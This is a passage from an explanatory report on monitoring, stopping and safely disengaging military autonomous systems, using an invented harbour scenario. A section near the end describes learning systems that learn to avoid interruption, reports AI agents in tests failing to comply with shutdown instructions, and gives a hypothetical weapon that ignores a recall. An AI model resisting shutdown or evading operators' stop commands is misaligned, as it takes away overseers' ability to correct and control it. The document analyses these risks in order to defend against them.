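The interface must also be easy for trained operators to understand and must show which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. It must give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, three top officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the incoming data and the way units use the system, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct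 unintended behaviour discovered in service.

Much of this would not apply to the harbour defences if they were American. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases with people on them against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects. The gun would qualify for this exemption, but it would still have to meet the general design and testing rules. The boats and surveillance drones would not have to meet those rules because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, even though the trouble began when a boat swerved and a drone dived.

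It is also unclear how closely programmes follow the Pentagon's guidance on monitoring. Congress's auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the department's several hundred AI projects for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but six officials said their teams had already identified risks in operational use.

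### Broken limits, bad limits and unfamiliar conditions

A monitor is most useful when a system breaks a limit. A simple comparison with the limit shows when one of Nation A's boats has left its patrol area, or when the gun has started a fourth engagement without renewed permission.

The harbour shot is harder to deal with because the gun does something nobody wanted while obeying every limit, so no check against those limits can detect it. Under the directive's definitions, the shot is an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against something that commanders and operators did not intend to target. The White House memorandum of June 2026 is narrower. It defines AI incident response as covering degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so a gun that performed exactly as designed might not qualify as an incident. After Nation B has lost a drone, Nation C can add a limit, such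 as holding fire on any drone circling a friendly boat. A monitor could then catch the next such shot, because it would break that limit.

A system can also leave its domain of use without breaking a limit or doing any harm. Suppose Nation C tested the gun in clear weather and fog arrives. The gun may keep working perfectly, but Nation C can no longer use the test results to predict how often it will be wrong. A monitor can detect this if Nation C set a limit on visibility and installed a sensor for it, but it will miss an important change that nobody thought to measure, such as a new type of drone with an unusual radar reflection.

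*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that machine learning makes such gaps hard to close. Users often can't see how a large neural network gets from an input to an output, so they may not know which mistakes are possible, and can't restrict the system's deployment to avoid them. This seems right for limits aimed at particular mistakes. But limits on area, time and number of shots still help, because they cap the damage from any kind of mistake.

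### Automatic detectors

The simplest detector is a rule-based runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a system's behaviour against set limits while it operates. It has to trigger before the system reaches a limit, because machines take time to stop. A boat travelling at speed v, with a reaction delay t and a braking deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 12 metres a second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared, that comes to 18 + 60, or 78 metres. To keep this boat inside a boundary straight ahead, the monitor has to trigger at least 78 metres before it.

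Engineers prefer to keep such monitors simple because they can then test them far more thoroughly than the AI being monitored. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the best-known arrangement. A complicated controller runs the machine, and a simple, well-understood one takes over if the machine is about to enter conditions from which the simple one couldn't recover. The American F-16 fighter has had a similar system since 2014. Its software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot is about to hit the ground.

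A monitor is only as reliable as its rules and inputs. If an enemy feeds a boat false satellite navigation signals that place it inside its patrol area, a monitor that uses the same receiver will not detect that the boat has left.

Statistical checks look for unfamiliar inputs instead of broken rules. They measure how far a new observation lies from the data that engineers used to build or test the system. Suppose that in Nation C's tests fast drones usually flew high and slow ones flew low, with a correlation of 0.8 between speed and altitude. A drone arrives that is 1.5 standard deviations faster than average and 1.5 lower. Neither figure is remarkable by itself. A standard measure that allows for the correlation, the Mahalanobis distance, combines them as

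d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

where x and y are the two deviations and r is the correlation. With x = 1.5, y = −1.5 and r = 0.8, d is about 4.7, which is very unusual. A drone that was equally fast but 1.5 standard deviations higher than average would score only about 1.6.

The checks become less dependable with images, which have far more than two features. One method that takes little computation uses the classifier's own confidence. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017) that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs and about those they get wrong. But in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that looked like noise or abstract patterns to people and that a network classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.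 Methods that model the training data directly can also fail. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

A familiar input is not necessarily safe. A surveillance drone diving at a boat may look much like the attack drones in Nation C's data, which is why the gun fires at it.

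Comparing separate sensors catches a different kind of error. If a radar and a camera disagree about an object's position or type, at least one is wrong, and the system can hold fire while it checks. Suppose each sensor misidentifies one object in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about one object in 10,000. But if there is also one object in 1,000 that both sensors misidentify for the same reason, perhaps its shape, both are wrong about 11 objects in 10,000. Nearly all of those errors come from the shared weakness, so adding a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help.

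Shared weaknesses are common even among components built by different people. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Extra sensors can even cause errors, as additional radars did when they produced the Patriot's ghost tracks in 2003. In the harbour, the radar and the camera would correctly agree that a drone was diving. Only a source that identified whose drone it was, such as a working IFF reply or a link to Nation B's control room, could disagree.

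### Human supervisors

A person may recognise a situation that no rule or statistic covers. Wood and Rebera base much of their case for human oversight on this ability. They argue that people notice morally important details that nobody can write down as rules, since if anyone could, engineers would have programmed them into the machines. They concede that a supervisor may lack the understanding, speed or state of mind to do this. Boardman and McNeish add that live supervision may fail because an enemy jams the link, the weapon has to respond too fast, or one person has too many systems to watch. Speed will probably become a bigger obstacle. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the American military expects in its April 2026 targeting doctrine that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle".

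People are also bad at watching for rare events, even with enough time and information. Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial, and to respond to its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

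Rarity by itself makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A gun crew would be watching for mistaken engagements, which are hopefully much rarer than that.

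A reliable automated system can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. When the gauges were their only task, they caught nearly all of the faults under both conditions. This is a reason not to give the gun's supervisor a second job, though Mackworth's observers had only one task and still got worse when the signals were faint and brief.

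People also follow automated advice they have the means to reject. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students in a simulated cockpit a computer aid that was usually right, alongside gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

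Hepworth and colleagues call this over-trust, where operators are too confident in a machine's abilities and overlook its errors. The opposite, under-trust, leads them to neglect a useful system and take on extra work. Knowledge of AI seems to affect which of the two occurs. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

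None of these experiments tested trained crews in combat, so their percentages should not be used directly in a weapon's safety calculation. Training might improve performance, but it can also make it worse, as it did in 2003 for Patriot crews whom the Army had told to trust the system.

### Why most alarms are false

An alarm seems the obvious remedy for a supervisor's wandering attention. Suppose Nation C adds a monitor to the gun and runs it for 5,000 hours, or about seven months without a break. The gun develops one real fault per 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 95% of faults, and it gives one false alarm per 100 hours. The crew can then expect:

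- 5 real faults, of which the monitor catches 4.75
- 50 false alarms
- 54.75 alarms in all, of which 4.75 ÷ 54.75, or about 9%, are real

A monitor that catches 95% of faults is therefore wrong about ten times out of eleven when it sounds an alarm. The 95% is the chance of an alarm given a fault, but the crew needs to know the chance of a fault given an alarm, which depends on how rare faults are, as in the Patriot example. Making the gun more reliable lowers that chance. With one fault per 10,000 hours and the same monitor, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

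The crew hears an alarm about every four days and a real one about every six weeks, so they will probably learn to ignore the alarms and end up trusting the gun by default. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995) that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. An alarm that was right half the time got a response about half the time. If Nation C's crew did the same when only 9% of alarms are true, they would act on fewer than one in ten of the gun's real faults, even though the monitor catches 95% of them. This extrapolates well beyond the conditions of the experiment, but it is plausible that crews respond less often to less reliable alarms.

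### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms. Suppose Nation C can choose between three settings for its 5,000 hours:

| Setting | Faults caught | False alarms | Faults missed | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 99% | 250 | 0.05 | 2% |
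| Middle | 95% | 50 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Strict | 80% | 5 | 1 | 44% |

The best setting depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. If a missed fault is R times as bad, the total harm is the number of false alarms plus R times the number of missed faults. The strict setting does the least harm when R is below 60, the middle setting when R is between 60 and 1,000, and the sensitive setting when R is higher. By this calculation, a missed fault that might kill an allied crew could easily justify the sensitive setting. But the calculation assumes that Nation C's crew takes the 250th false alarm as seriously as the first.

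The consequences of an error also change during an operation. A false alarm that makes the gun hold fire does almost no harm on a quiet night but could let an attacker through during a raid, so a threshold that was right may be wrong ten minutes later. The Department of Defense accepts this kind of trade-off. In its directive, it asks programmes to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and states that this does not mean removing the risk by never engaging. The developers of the F-16's ground-collision system made a similar choice. They ranked "do not impede" the pilot above preventing crashes, since pilots would turn off a system that kept interfering.

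Nation C can improve the trade-off by using a second detector to confirm each alarm. If the second detector confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms, the middle setting yields about 4.3 real alarms and 5 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are then real, but the expected number of missed faults rises from 0.25 to about 0.7. Confirmation also takes time, and a gun with three seconds to act may not have enough. Nation C could also make each false alarm less disruptive, for example by delaying a single shot after a doubtful reading and halting the gun only after a stronger one. What the gun should do while halted is a separate design problem.

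All these calculations depend on a catch rate that is hard to measure in service. If the gun has five real faults in 5,000 hours and the monitor catches all five, the true catch rate could still be as low as 55%, because a monitor with that rate would catch all five about once in 20 times. Waiting for enough real faults would take years. Airport security services avoid this wait by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. This measures how many weapons the baggage screeners miss, and it means they see weapons more often. Nation C could likewise feed simulated faults to its monitor and crew, provided everyone was certain the gun could not fire during the exercise.

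## Disengaging and deactivating a system safely

Once a crew or a monitor has noticed a problem, somebody has to decide how much of the system to stop. Stopping too little leaves the fault running, while stopping too much can leave a boat adrift in a shipping channel or a harbour without its defences. The options, from mildest to strongest, are:

| Stop | What it needs | When it is too late |
| --- | --- | --- |
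| Abort one attack | A weapon that accepts a cancel command in the middle of an attack | Once a shell has left the barrel, or a guided missile is too close to turn away |
| Hold fire | A mode in which the sensors keep tracking while the weapon stays locked | For shots already in the air |
| Hand control to a person | Someone with training, working controls and a clear display | When that person needs longer to understand the situation than there is left |
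| Return or loiter | Navigation, fuel and a clear route | When the remaining fuel won't cover the trip |
| Shut down | A way to cut power that doesn't rely on the faulty software | When momentum will carry the machine into the hazard anyway |
| Self-destruct | A charge that neither an accident nor an enemy can easily set off | When the debris would fall on friendly forces |

The first four options disengage the system, and the last two deactivate it. They are ordered by how much the owner gives up, not by how safely they stop the system. A surveillance drone that shuts down in flight will fall on whatever is below it, so loitering is usually safer.

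U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". How quickly operators must be able to stop the weapon therefore depends on the target. Nation C might tolerate one mistaken shot from the harbour gun at an uncrewed drone, but operators must be able to stop the gun before it fires at all on a helicopter with people on board.

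Handing control to a person fails if nobody nearby has the controls. In June 2025, an uncrewed boat capsized the support boat that was towing it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, explains that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, including the support boat it was tied to. The support boat's captain had no way to take control of it. Another crew pulled him from the water about three minutes after the trouble began. The drone boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their operating mode.

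It can also be too late to stop a system that has not yet broken any limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The paper therefore distinguishes between the states that obey a system's limits and the smaller set from which the system can keep obeying them. Suppose one of Nation A's faster boats can brake at 4 metres per second squared and is 30 metres from a pier. It can stop in time if it is moving at about 15 metres a second, but not at 20. (The harbour figures are again invented.)

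### A simple controller in reserve

Sha's arrangement, in which a simple controller takes over from a complicated one, is known as the Simplex architecture. It belongs to a family of designs called run-time assurance. It has three parts: a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. In one common version, they repeat the following steps many times a second:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
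2. The monitor calculates where that command would leave the machine a moment later.
3. Starting from that predicted position, the monitor simulates the backup controller's manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt.
4. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a safe state, the switch lets the proposed command through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose Nation A's boat is heading for the breakwater at 20 metres a second, and the monitor checks it twice a second. The boat travels 10 metres between checks and needs 50 metres to stop. At 65 metres from the breakwater, the monitor lets it continue, because it will still have 55 metres at the next check. At 55 metres the backup controller takes over and stops the boat with 5 metres to spare.

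The boat starts with a way to stop safely, and the switch rejects any command that would leave it without one. This works however badly the main controller behaves, so engineers can replace the main controller's software without verifying the backup again. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the main controller. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the monitor models the boat. For example, a strong current or a rope around the propeller would lengthen the stopping distance. Engineers can allow for this by having the monitor check a range of possible paths, but the backup will then take over sooner and more often.

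Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out machinery. The backup could instead keep control until the system meets a separate condition, such as that a person has checked what went wrong. This seems better suited to a gun than to a boat that has merely come too close to a buoy.

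Airliners use this kind of backup too. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex main controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that engineers don't have to prove the backup safe in advance if the system checks each of its plans during operation. The machine stores the last plan that passed and follows it if the backup then proposes a bad one. In one of their case studies, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

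### The record of automatic ground collision avoidance

The ground-collision system on American F-16s is probably the best-documented military use of this design. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another F-16, ordered him three times by radio to recover, but the only person who could carry out the order was unconscious. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

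The system's designers made it wait until almost the last moment to start a recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues say this helped pilots trust it.

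Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. That is strong evidence of reliability, though a system that failed on average once in 560 recoveries would still have about a 5% chance of such a record. In service, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because its count is older. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground, the cause of three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

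The counts of saves don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't confirm the 98%. According to Shapiro, incomplete accident data had also led the Air Force to halt the programme in the 1990s. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a military doctor, received a study that gave the number of accidents but not the hours flown. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

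A backup can also fail at the same time as the system it protects. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes an F-16 that partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff in South Korea in May 2023. Within 30 seconds, the pilot had lost the main navigation system, outside communications and the ground-collision system. He ejected safely, but the aircraft crashed. Nation C should therefore give the gun's cut-off its own power supply.

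Ground collision is also unusually easy for a backup controller to handle. The ground stays where the map shows it, levelling the wings and pulling up is nearly always right, and pilots almost never intend to crash. Even so, the designers had to block automatic recoveries during landing and aerial refuelling. A similar lock, triggered by the tow rope, might have protected the captain in California regardless of the message from the dock. A backup controller for the harbour gun would be much harder to design, because no single action is safe in response to every software error.

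### When contact fails

A stop command is useful only if it arrives, so designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do after a lost link, when its operators can no longer reach it. The machine usually detects a lost link through a heartbeat, a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals. Each heartbeat resets a timer on the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine carries out a pre-set response, such as stopping, returning home or holding fire.

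Suppose Nation A's boat is moving at 20 metres a second, has a 10-second timer and takes five seconds to stop. After contact fails, it travels 200 metres before the timer runs out. It then slows steadily, averaging 10 metres a second, and covers another 50 metres before stopping about 250 metres from where it lost contact. A two-second timer would reduce the first distance to 40 metres and the total to about 90.

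The shorter timer also stops the boat whenever the link drops out for more than two seconds. Radio links over water drop out often, for example when a ship passes in between. If the link fails 20 times an hour for two seconds on average, and short failures are much more common than long ones (an exponential distribution), Nation A can expect:

| Timer | Distance travelled after contact fails | Unnecessary stops |
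| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 90 metres | About 7 an hour |
| 5 seconds | 150 metres | Between 1 and 2 an hour |
| 10 seconds | 250 metres | About 1 every 7 hours |

Nation A can do better by responding in two stages. Suppose the boat slows to 5 metres a second after two seconds without a heartbeat, and stops completely after ten. It then travels about 111 metres in all, less than half as far as with the simple 10-second timer, and comes to a complete stop no more often. It would still slow down about seven times an hour, which may annoy its crew but is less dangerous than stopping in a busy channel.

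A heartbeat shows that the link and the control station's computer are working, but not that anyone is watching, because the computer will keep sending heartbeats even if the operator is asleep. Requiring the operator to press a switch every few minutes would address this, but it would also add another task and another source of unnecessary stops.

American policy has become less specific about what a weapon must do when it loses contact with its operator. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking targets after losing contact unless an operator had already chosen those targets. The 2023 edition omits this rule. It lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in general. Designers have more freedom to choose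 a response that suits the weapon, but the directive no longer sets a specific minimum for lost communications.

### Where it is safe to stop

A system also needs a safe state to end in, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and aircraft that can hover may stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving and can circle instead. Whether stopping or circling is safe depends on what else is nearby.

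In May 2025 the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats in an exercise when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reports that the idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and that crews took until nine the next morning to tow them to shore. More than a dozen boats had stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. All were running Lattice, control software made by the defence company Anduril. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said in response to the reports that its failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests.

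Idling may well have been the right response for any one of those boats, because a boat that doesn't follow its instructions is usually less dangerous standing still than moving. But when many boats share the same software, they may all stop at once, and their owner needs enough towboats to collect them. Two months later, another drone boat ran into a stalled one off California. Nation A could reduce the risk of collision by having its boats leave the shipping channel before they stop, provided their navigation and steering still work. It could also fit lights and a radio beacon that switch on whenever a boat is idle, preferably powered by their own battery.

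Nation C has a worse choice, because making the gun hold fire protects Nation B's drones but endangers the harbour. Suppose an attack drone flies at 40 metres a second, and the gun has a range of 1,500 metres and needs three seconds to shoot it down. The attacker would cross that range in 37.5 seconds. If the gun starts holding fire just as the attacker comes into range, Nation C has about 34 seconds to find out what is wrong and restore the gun before it is too late to stop the attacker. A crew that stops the gun for two minutes to investigate accepts the risk of an attack in that time.

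This suggests that the gun needs more than one safe state. On a quiet night, it could hold fire completely. During a raid, it could keep firing at targets that a second sensor had confirmed, or delay stopping until another weapon had taken over its sector. Somebody has to choose the right state for the situation, and that person can also be wrong. More states also make it harder for the crew to know what the gun will do when they press stop.

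Safe responses may also conflict within one machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and about to leave its permitted area. If separate backups handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Whether it is worth the money depends on what lies beyond the boundary, such as an empty field or another country.

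### Jamming and forged commands

An enemy can exploit a system's response to a lost link. If Nation A's boats stop whenever they lose contact, anyone with a strong enough jammer can halt the whole patrol. If the boats carry on, the same jammer prevents Nation A from stopping them. Nation A might reasonably let its unarmed boats continue for a few minutes under their onboard monitors, but it should be much more cautious about letting an armed system do so.

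Jamming may also prevent the pre-set response. A drone needs its location to return home after losing contact, and an enemy that jams the control link will probably try to jam satellite navigation too. The Daily Upside relays a Reuters report that Ukrainian military personnel found Anduril's Ghost drone struggled with Russian jamming of satellite navigation. A drone that loses satellite navigation needs another way to navigate, or a response that doesn't depend on its location, such as landing where it is.

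Forging a stop command requires more skill than jamming but can do more damage, because an enemy can choose when to stop the gun, such as just before a raid. The standard defence is to attach to each command a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate. The gun performs the same calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. Each command also carries a number that increases with each one sent, so the gun can reject a genuine stop command that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

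These checks can also block a genuine stop command. If Nation C changes its keys and one control station misses the update, the gun will reject that station's commands as forgeries. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was similarly missing identification codes. One compromise is to make stopping easier than restarting. A crew member beside the gun could stop it with a physical switch and no key, while restarting it would require a valid code and a second person's approval. An enemy would then have to reach the breakwater to use the switch.

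Codes don't protect against mistakes by authorised people. The operator on the dock in California was presumably entitled to send messages to the boat, so a code probably wouldn't have stopped the same mistaken keystroke on an armed system. A physical lock on the machine or confirmation by a second person is more useful against such errors. The U.S. Department of Defense requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering to match the possible consequences of unauthorised interference, but leaves the choice of method to each programme.

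### Systems that learn from being stopped

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. If operators often stop it in certain places, and stopping reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid those places, even without understanding what a stop command is. This matters most for systems that keep learning in service, though a system may also learn this behavior in training and keep it after its developers turn learning off.

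In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford call a learning system safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it ultimately learns to do when nobody interrupts it. Whether a system meets this condition depends on details of the learning method.

Suppose one of Nation A's boats can take a long route worth 6 points or a short one through a channel worth 10. A crew member turns it back on half of its trips through the channel, and it then scores 0. Some learning methods, such as SARSA, estimate a route's value from what the boat actually did next. Ignoring refinements, SARSA values the channel at (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5 points, so the boat learns to avoid interruption by taking the long route. Another method, Q-learning, estimates a route's value from the best action available at each point, whether or not the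 boat was allowed to take it. It values the channel at 10, so the boat keeps using the channel despite the interruptions.

A boat trained with Q-learning does not learn from being stopped that it was doing anything wrong. If the crew stopped it because the channel was dangerous, Nation A still has to change the reward or close the channel. The theory also requires the boat to explore. A boat that the crew stops every time at the channel's entrance will never discover what lies beyond it, so Orseau and Armstrong let some interruptions fail early in training and make these failures rarer over time. Failed interruptions are acceptable in a simulator, but Nation A could hardly allow them with real boats in a harbour.

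The problem gets harder when several systems learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes brakes by hand, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since the faster journey outweighs the small penalty for doing so. When snow makes the road dangerous, Adam wants to brake but doesn't dare. A malicious Adam could also use his interruptions to teach Bob's car dangerous habits.

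Something similar could happen in the harbour. Suppose Nation B's drone earns points for patrolling fast behind one of Nation A's boats, and Nation A's crew avoid stopping the boat when the drone is flying low behind it. The drone could learn to fly low because that keeps the boat moving. Nation A's stop command would still work, but its crew would be reluctant to use it, and neither country's engineers would have intended this.

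El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a different condition, dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that interruptions neither prevent the systems from exploring nor affect how each system updates its estimates for a given situation and set of actions. Q-learning can meet this condition if every system sees what all the others do. If each sees only its own actions, Q-learning can fail even in very simple games, because a system may mistake another's interrupted behaviour for its normal behaviour. Telling every system when an interruption occurs solves this problem, because each can then leave the affected experience out of its learning.

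In the harbour, Nation A would have to send a signal whenever it stopped a boat, and Nation B's software would have to use that signal correctly. The mathematical results also assume that there are a limited number of situations and that every system can fully observe them, which is far from true of a harbour at night. The results are mainly useful for identifying what information the two countries would need to share.

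AI agents in some recent tests have failed to comply with instructions to shut down. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that a weapon could likewise resist a stop command that conflicted with its mission. It gives the hypothetical example of a weapon that ignores a recall because its orders are to defend "at all costs". This possibility is a good reason to keep the stop separate from the software that learns. A circuit that physically disconnects a gun's trigger will work whatever the software has learned, though it would not have helped Adam, whose brakes worked.

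## How systems that each work alone go wrong together

Nation A can stop its boats, Nation B its drones and Nation C its gun. On the night of the invented harbour accident, though, none of the three crews would have seen a reason to, because each machine was doing what its own country had built it to do. The trouble came from the combination. An analyst who wants to find such trouble in advance can look for six mechanisms:

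| Mechanism | How it works | In the harbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback loop | Each system reacts to the other's reaction | A boat swerves, a drone comes lower to look, and the boat swerves away from the drone |
| Conflicting classifications | Two systems identify one object differently | Nation B's network lists a drone as its own while the gun lists it as an attacker |
| Spread of a false detection | Systems treat a report they received as something they saw | A drone mistakes a gull for an attacker, and the boats pass the report on to the gun |
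| Competition | Two systems need the same airspace, radio channel or target | A boat and a drone both chase the nearest contact and leave another unwatched |
| Safe state as hazard | A system stops or withdraws as designed and gets in another's way | A boat that has lost its link stops in the path of a second boat |
| Shared error | Several systems use the same model or training data | The gun and the drones both mistake the same fishing buoy for a mine |

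Systems trained separately may also learn mismatched behaviours. One of these mechanisms can trigger another, as when the loop between the boat and the drone produced the dive that the gun then misread.

### A loop between the boats and the drones

Suppose Nation B shares its drones' threat score with Nation A, whose boats use it to decide how sharply to manoeuvre. The boats set their manoeuvring at 1.2 times the score. The drones treat erratic movement on the water as suspicious, so they set the score at 0.9 times the boats' manoeuvring. (These figures, like all the harbour figures below, are invented.)

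Each full cycle multiplies the boats' manoeuvring by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. Engineers call this product the loop gain. After n cycles the manoeuvring has grown by a factor of 1.08ⁿ, so it doubles when

n = ln 2 / ln 1.08 ≈ 9

If a swerve around a log starts at level 10, the level reaches about 20 after nine cycles, 40 after 18 and 80 after 27. If each cycle takes two seconds, 27 cycles take 54 seconds.

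Neither country would find this in its own tests. If Nation A feeds its boats a constant threat score of 10, they manoeuvre at 12 and stay there. If Nation B flies its drones over a boat that manoeuvres at a constant 10, the score stays at 9. The reactions escalate only when the product of the two multipliers, here 1.2 and 0.9, exceeds 1, and each country knows only its own multiplier. Nation A's boats would be stable with any drone multiplier below about 0.83. If Nation B had used 0.8 for years and then raised it to 0.9 in a routine update, Nation A's boats would become unstable without any change to their own software.

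The most direct remedy is to lower the gain. If Nation A reduces its gain from 1.2 to 1.0, the product of the two countries' gains (the loop gain, g) falls to 0.9, and a disturbance halves in about seven cycles. But a loop gain just under 1 still amplifies a continuing disturbance. If waves add one unit of manoeuvring in every cycle, the total settles at 1 / (1 − g), which is 10 units when g is 0.9 but only 2 when g is 0.5. The two countries should therefore aim for a loop gain well below 1.

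A cap on the boats' manoeuvring stops it from growing but doesn't end it. If the boats never manoeuvre above 25, they reach that level after about 12 cycles and stay there, which holds the drones' score at 22.5. This may be acceptable, depending on what else the score triggers. If the drones dive at a score of 20, the cap is too high, and Nation A would need one of about 22.

A delay by itself only slows the loop. With ten-second cycles, the manoeuvring doubles every 90 seconds instead of every 18, which at least gives a crew time to notice. To end the loop, one side has to stop reacting long enough for the other to settle. If the boats ignore the drones' threat score for a while and hold a steady course, the score drops to zero, and the boats have nothing to react to when they start using it again. If they haven't passed the log by then, the loop starts again.

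Designers can also make a system less prone to switching back and forth when its input changes slightly. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a light that turns green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise, so that it flickers whenever the reading hovers around 50%. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a lower threshold for turning red than for turning green. A system with hysteresis can absorb instability in the system that feeds it, whereas two unstable systems in sequence may amplify it. The paper is about people working with AI assistants, but the same reasoning applies when both partners are machines.

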